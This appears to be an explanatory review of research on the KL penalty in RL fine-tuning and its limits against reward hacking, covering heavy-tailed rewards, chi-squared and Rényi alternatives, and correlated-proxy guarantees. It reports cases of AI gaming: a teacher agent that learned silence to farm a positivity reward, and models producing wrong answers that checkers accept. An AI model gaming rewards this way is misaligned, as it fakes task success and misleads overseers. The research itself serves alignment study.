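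This search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores do not prove that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors did depend on quality in an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, which would explain why true performance fell as models optimised a learned reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

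The tail can also change when a model looks for flaws in the reward model. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a fatter upper tail than a bell curve's. This doesn't establish that the tail was heavy in the theorem's sense, because an exponential tail is also fatter than a bell curve's and doesn't count as heavy. But a second reward model's scores for the same outputs rose at first and then fell, while the reward used in training kept rising.

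### Staying close to a model that is guessing

The penalty also relies on the base model being safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a good predictor of people must assign some probability to actions those people would never take, because its training data is too limited to rule them out. Fine-tuning can then make those actions common while incurring only a small KL penalty.

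Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions. Training a predictor makes KL(people‖base) small, and the penalty keeps KL(fine-tuned‖base) small, but neither limits KL(fine-tuned‖people). Suppose people never take a certain action and the base model takes it once in a thousand attempts. If the fine-tuned model is identical to the base model, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is zero but KL(fine-tuned‖people) is infinite.

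Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian predictor, which assigns some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until some event E, then do whatever maximises the reward. If E has never happened, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the hypothesis that people will always behave as usual, so the data provide no evidence against it.

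Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of one in a million. The predictor then gives any sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. An agent that starts maximising reward after E therefore has a total divergence of at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. If the reward is wrong in a way that makes near-maximal reward dangerous, the penalty must be tight enough to rule out such a switch.

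An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. The agent played a teacher, another copy of the base model played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long exchange of silences earned a steady reward. The first silences used most of the allowance. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The agents with 10 nats did the same, less successfully. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

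Making the conversation longer with the same total KL allowance did not make the silences less frequent. A low average divergence per token can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total divergence. The experiment shows how a single early change can redirect everything the base model predicts afterwards. It did not test the theory's assumption that reward-maximising plans are generally simple.

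The base model's probability for an action can be high because people often take that action, or because the model has too little evidence to rule it out. The KL penalty permits the action equally in both cases. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic predictor, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the predictor assigns it 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

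If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic predictor's probabilities never exceed the true ones. Any agent within a given KL limit of this predictor is then within the same limit of the trusted people. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the predictor efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy.

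### Wrong answers that pass the check

Automatic checkers usually give rewards of 0 or 1, which rules out enormous errors in the reward. But a checker can still accept a wrong answer, such as a program that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that answers with equal rewards have the same odds relative to each other at the KL-regularised optimum as in the base model. Suppose the base model's answers are correct 20% of the time, wrong but accepted 5% of the time, and rejected otherwise. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 80% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, because the penalty preserves the base model's 4-to-1 ratio between them.

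Training can make the ratio worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the checker's reward can rise while correctness falls. This can happen because all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes correct answers more likely may do even more to raise the probability of wrong answers that the checker accepts. In experiments, *Wrong the Same Way* found more of these errors when the same trick worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

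Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from a complete record of training which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all right. The KL penalty uses only the model and the checker, so it cannot guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also losing correct ones. Their remedy adds information by auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. When a language model's answers were becoming less correct as its reward rose, a correction based on audits reversed the decline.

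### Penalising large increases in probability

For rare and extreme errors, developers can replace KL with a divergence that rises faster when a model makes an unlikely answer common. One option is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x)²/p₀(x) − 1

Raising the nonsense answer from one in a million to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

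change in average reward ≤ σ × √χ²

In the example, σ is about 1, so a gain of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 100. The limit also holds for heavy-tailed rewards if σ is finite.

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty also changes the optimum, because an answer's weight then grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. An agent that maximises average reward minus 10χ² gives the nonsense answer 51 times in a million, whereas the KL-regularised optimum at β = 10 multiplies that answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰.

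*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to learning directly from preference data. Zhang and colleagues study the wider family of Rényi divergences, which includes KL at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward. This does not guarantee that the true reward rises with the proxy.

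They tested the idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, exaggerating the reward model's scores by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Under a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. Some of this improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one, because all the runs used β = 1 and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises.

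### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. The two can differ by any amount where the base policy rarely goes. Let Δ be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

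(1/r) × (Δ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

This holds for any policy that only does things the base policy could also do. If developers can make the expression positive, they know the true reward has improved.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward with the given correlation. Their guaranteed gain is

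r × Δ − √((1 − r²) × (χ² − Δ²))

Suppose the base model's ordinary answers are equally likely to be good (true reward 1) or bad (true reward −1). The proxy scores these correctly but gives the one-in-a-million nonsense answer 1,000 instead of 0. That error lowers the correlation between the proxy and the true reward from 1 to 0.71.

| Fine-tuned model | Real gain | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee from Liu and colleagues |
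|---|---|---|---|
| 1% nonsense, good and bad answers equally common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% good, 20% bad, nonsense as rare as before | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% good, 15% bad, 0.07% nonsense | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The first model gets no credit for its large proxy gain under either guarantee. The second model also gets no credit, because both guarantees must hold for true rewards that disagree with the proxy about ordinary answers. The third model has the strongest guarantee for its distance from the base model, even though it gives the nonsense answer about 700 times as often. Developers must also estimate the correlation without knowing the true reward everywhere.

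Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings with flawed rewards. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in each situation. Besides using chi-squared, their penalty compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses were close to the base policy's actions but led to very different blood sugar levels. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

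The table gives the median true reward with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
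| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in every setting, but it barely improved on the base policy in pandemic response and did slightly worse than the base policy in diabetes treatment. For diabetes, most of the chi-squared method's gain came from comparing situations, since KL on situations and actions scored −48.9. For the chatbot, the difference between KL and chi-squared is small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers normally lack. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the chi-squared method across five environments.

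### Limiting a capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models how much information a reward must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list in case some prove unattainable. In the paper's example of an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

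The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or nothing outside a known group of similar outcomes. People's values are surely more regular than this, so the figure may be much too high.

The paper's more hopeful result limits an agent's capabilities with a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some penalty strength do better than those policies, provided that the policies are not all equally good. But the theorem gives no way to find that strength and no guarantee that a particular proxy will work. Its starting policies are also safe because they are incompetent, whereas a modern base model is competent.

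### What current training recipes do

Training recipes published in 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using it with automatic checkers as well as learned rewards. GRPO includes the penalty, but DAPO, a related algorithm, removes it (*BFS-PO*, 2026).

One reason to remove the KL penalty is that models trained to reason at length move far from their starting point anyway. *SPOGW* (2025) reports this argument but keeps a selective penalty, which holds the model close only to the reference model's better answers. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), which trains a small model to reason about videos, found that removing the penalty improved performance.

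Other comparisons are less clear. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0% for GRPO but lowered it from 54.1% to 53.3% for the paper's own method. *APO* (2025) found that, without the penalty, the reasoning of a model trained on text and images improved faster at first, then got worse as the model forgot earlier knowledge. With the penalty, the model improved steadily and did better on general tests.

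Some recent training methods keep the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to each token in training for mathematics, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, sets β to 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. The comparisons that favour removing the penalty mostly measure benchmark accuracy, so they provide little evidence of how well the penalty contains a wrong reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, extreme scores cannot occur, so developers lose little protection against them by removing the penalty. They still need another way to find wrong answers that the checker accepts.

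The penalty can also help in ways that its optimum does not explain. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared a single round of training with several rounds, updating the base model between them. The updates in theory only loosen the penalty, but training in rounds produced a significantly higher true reward at a similar proxy reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes.
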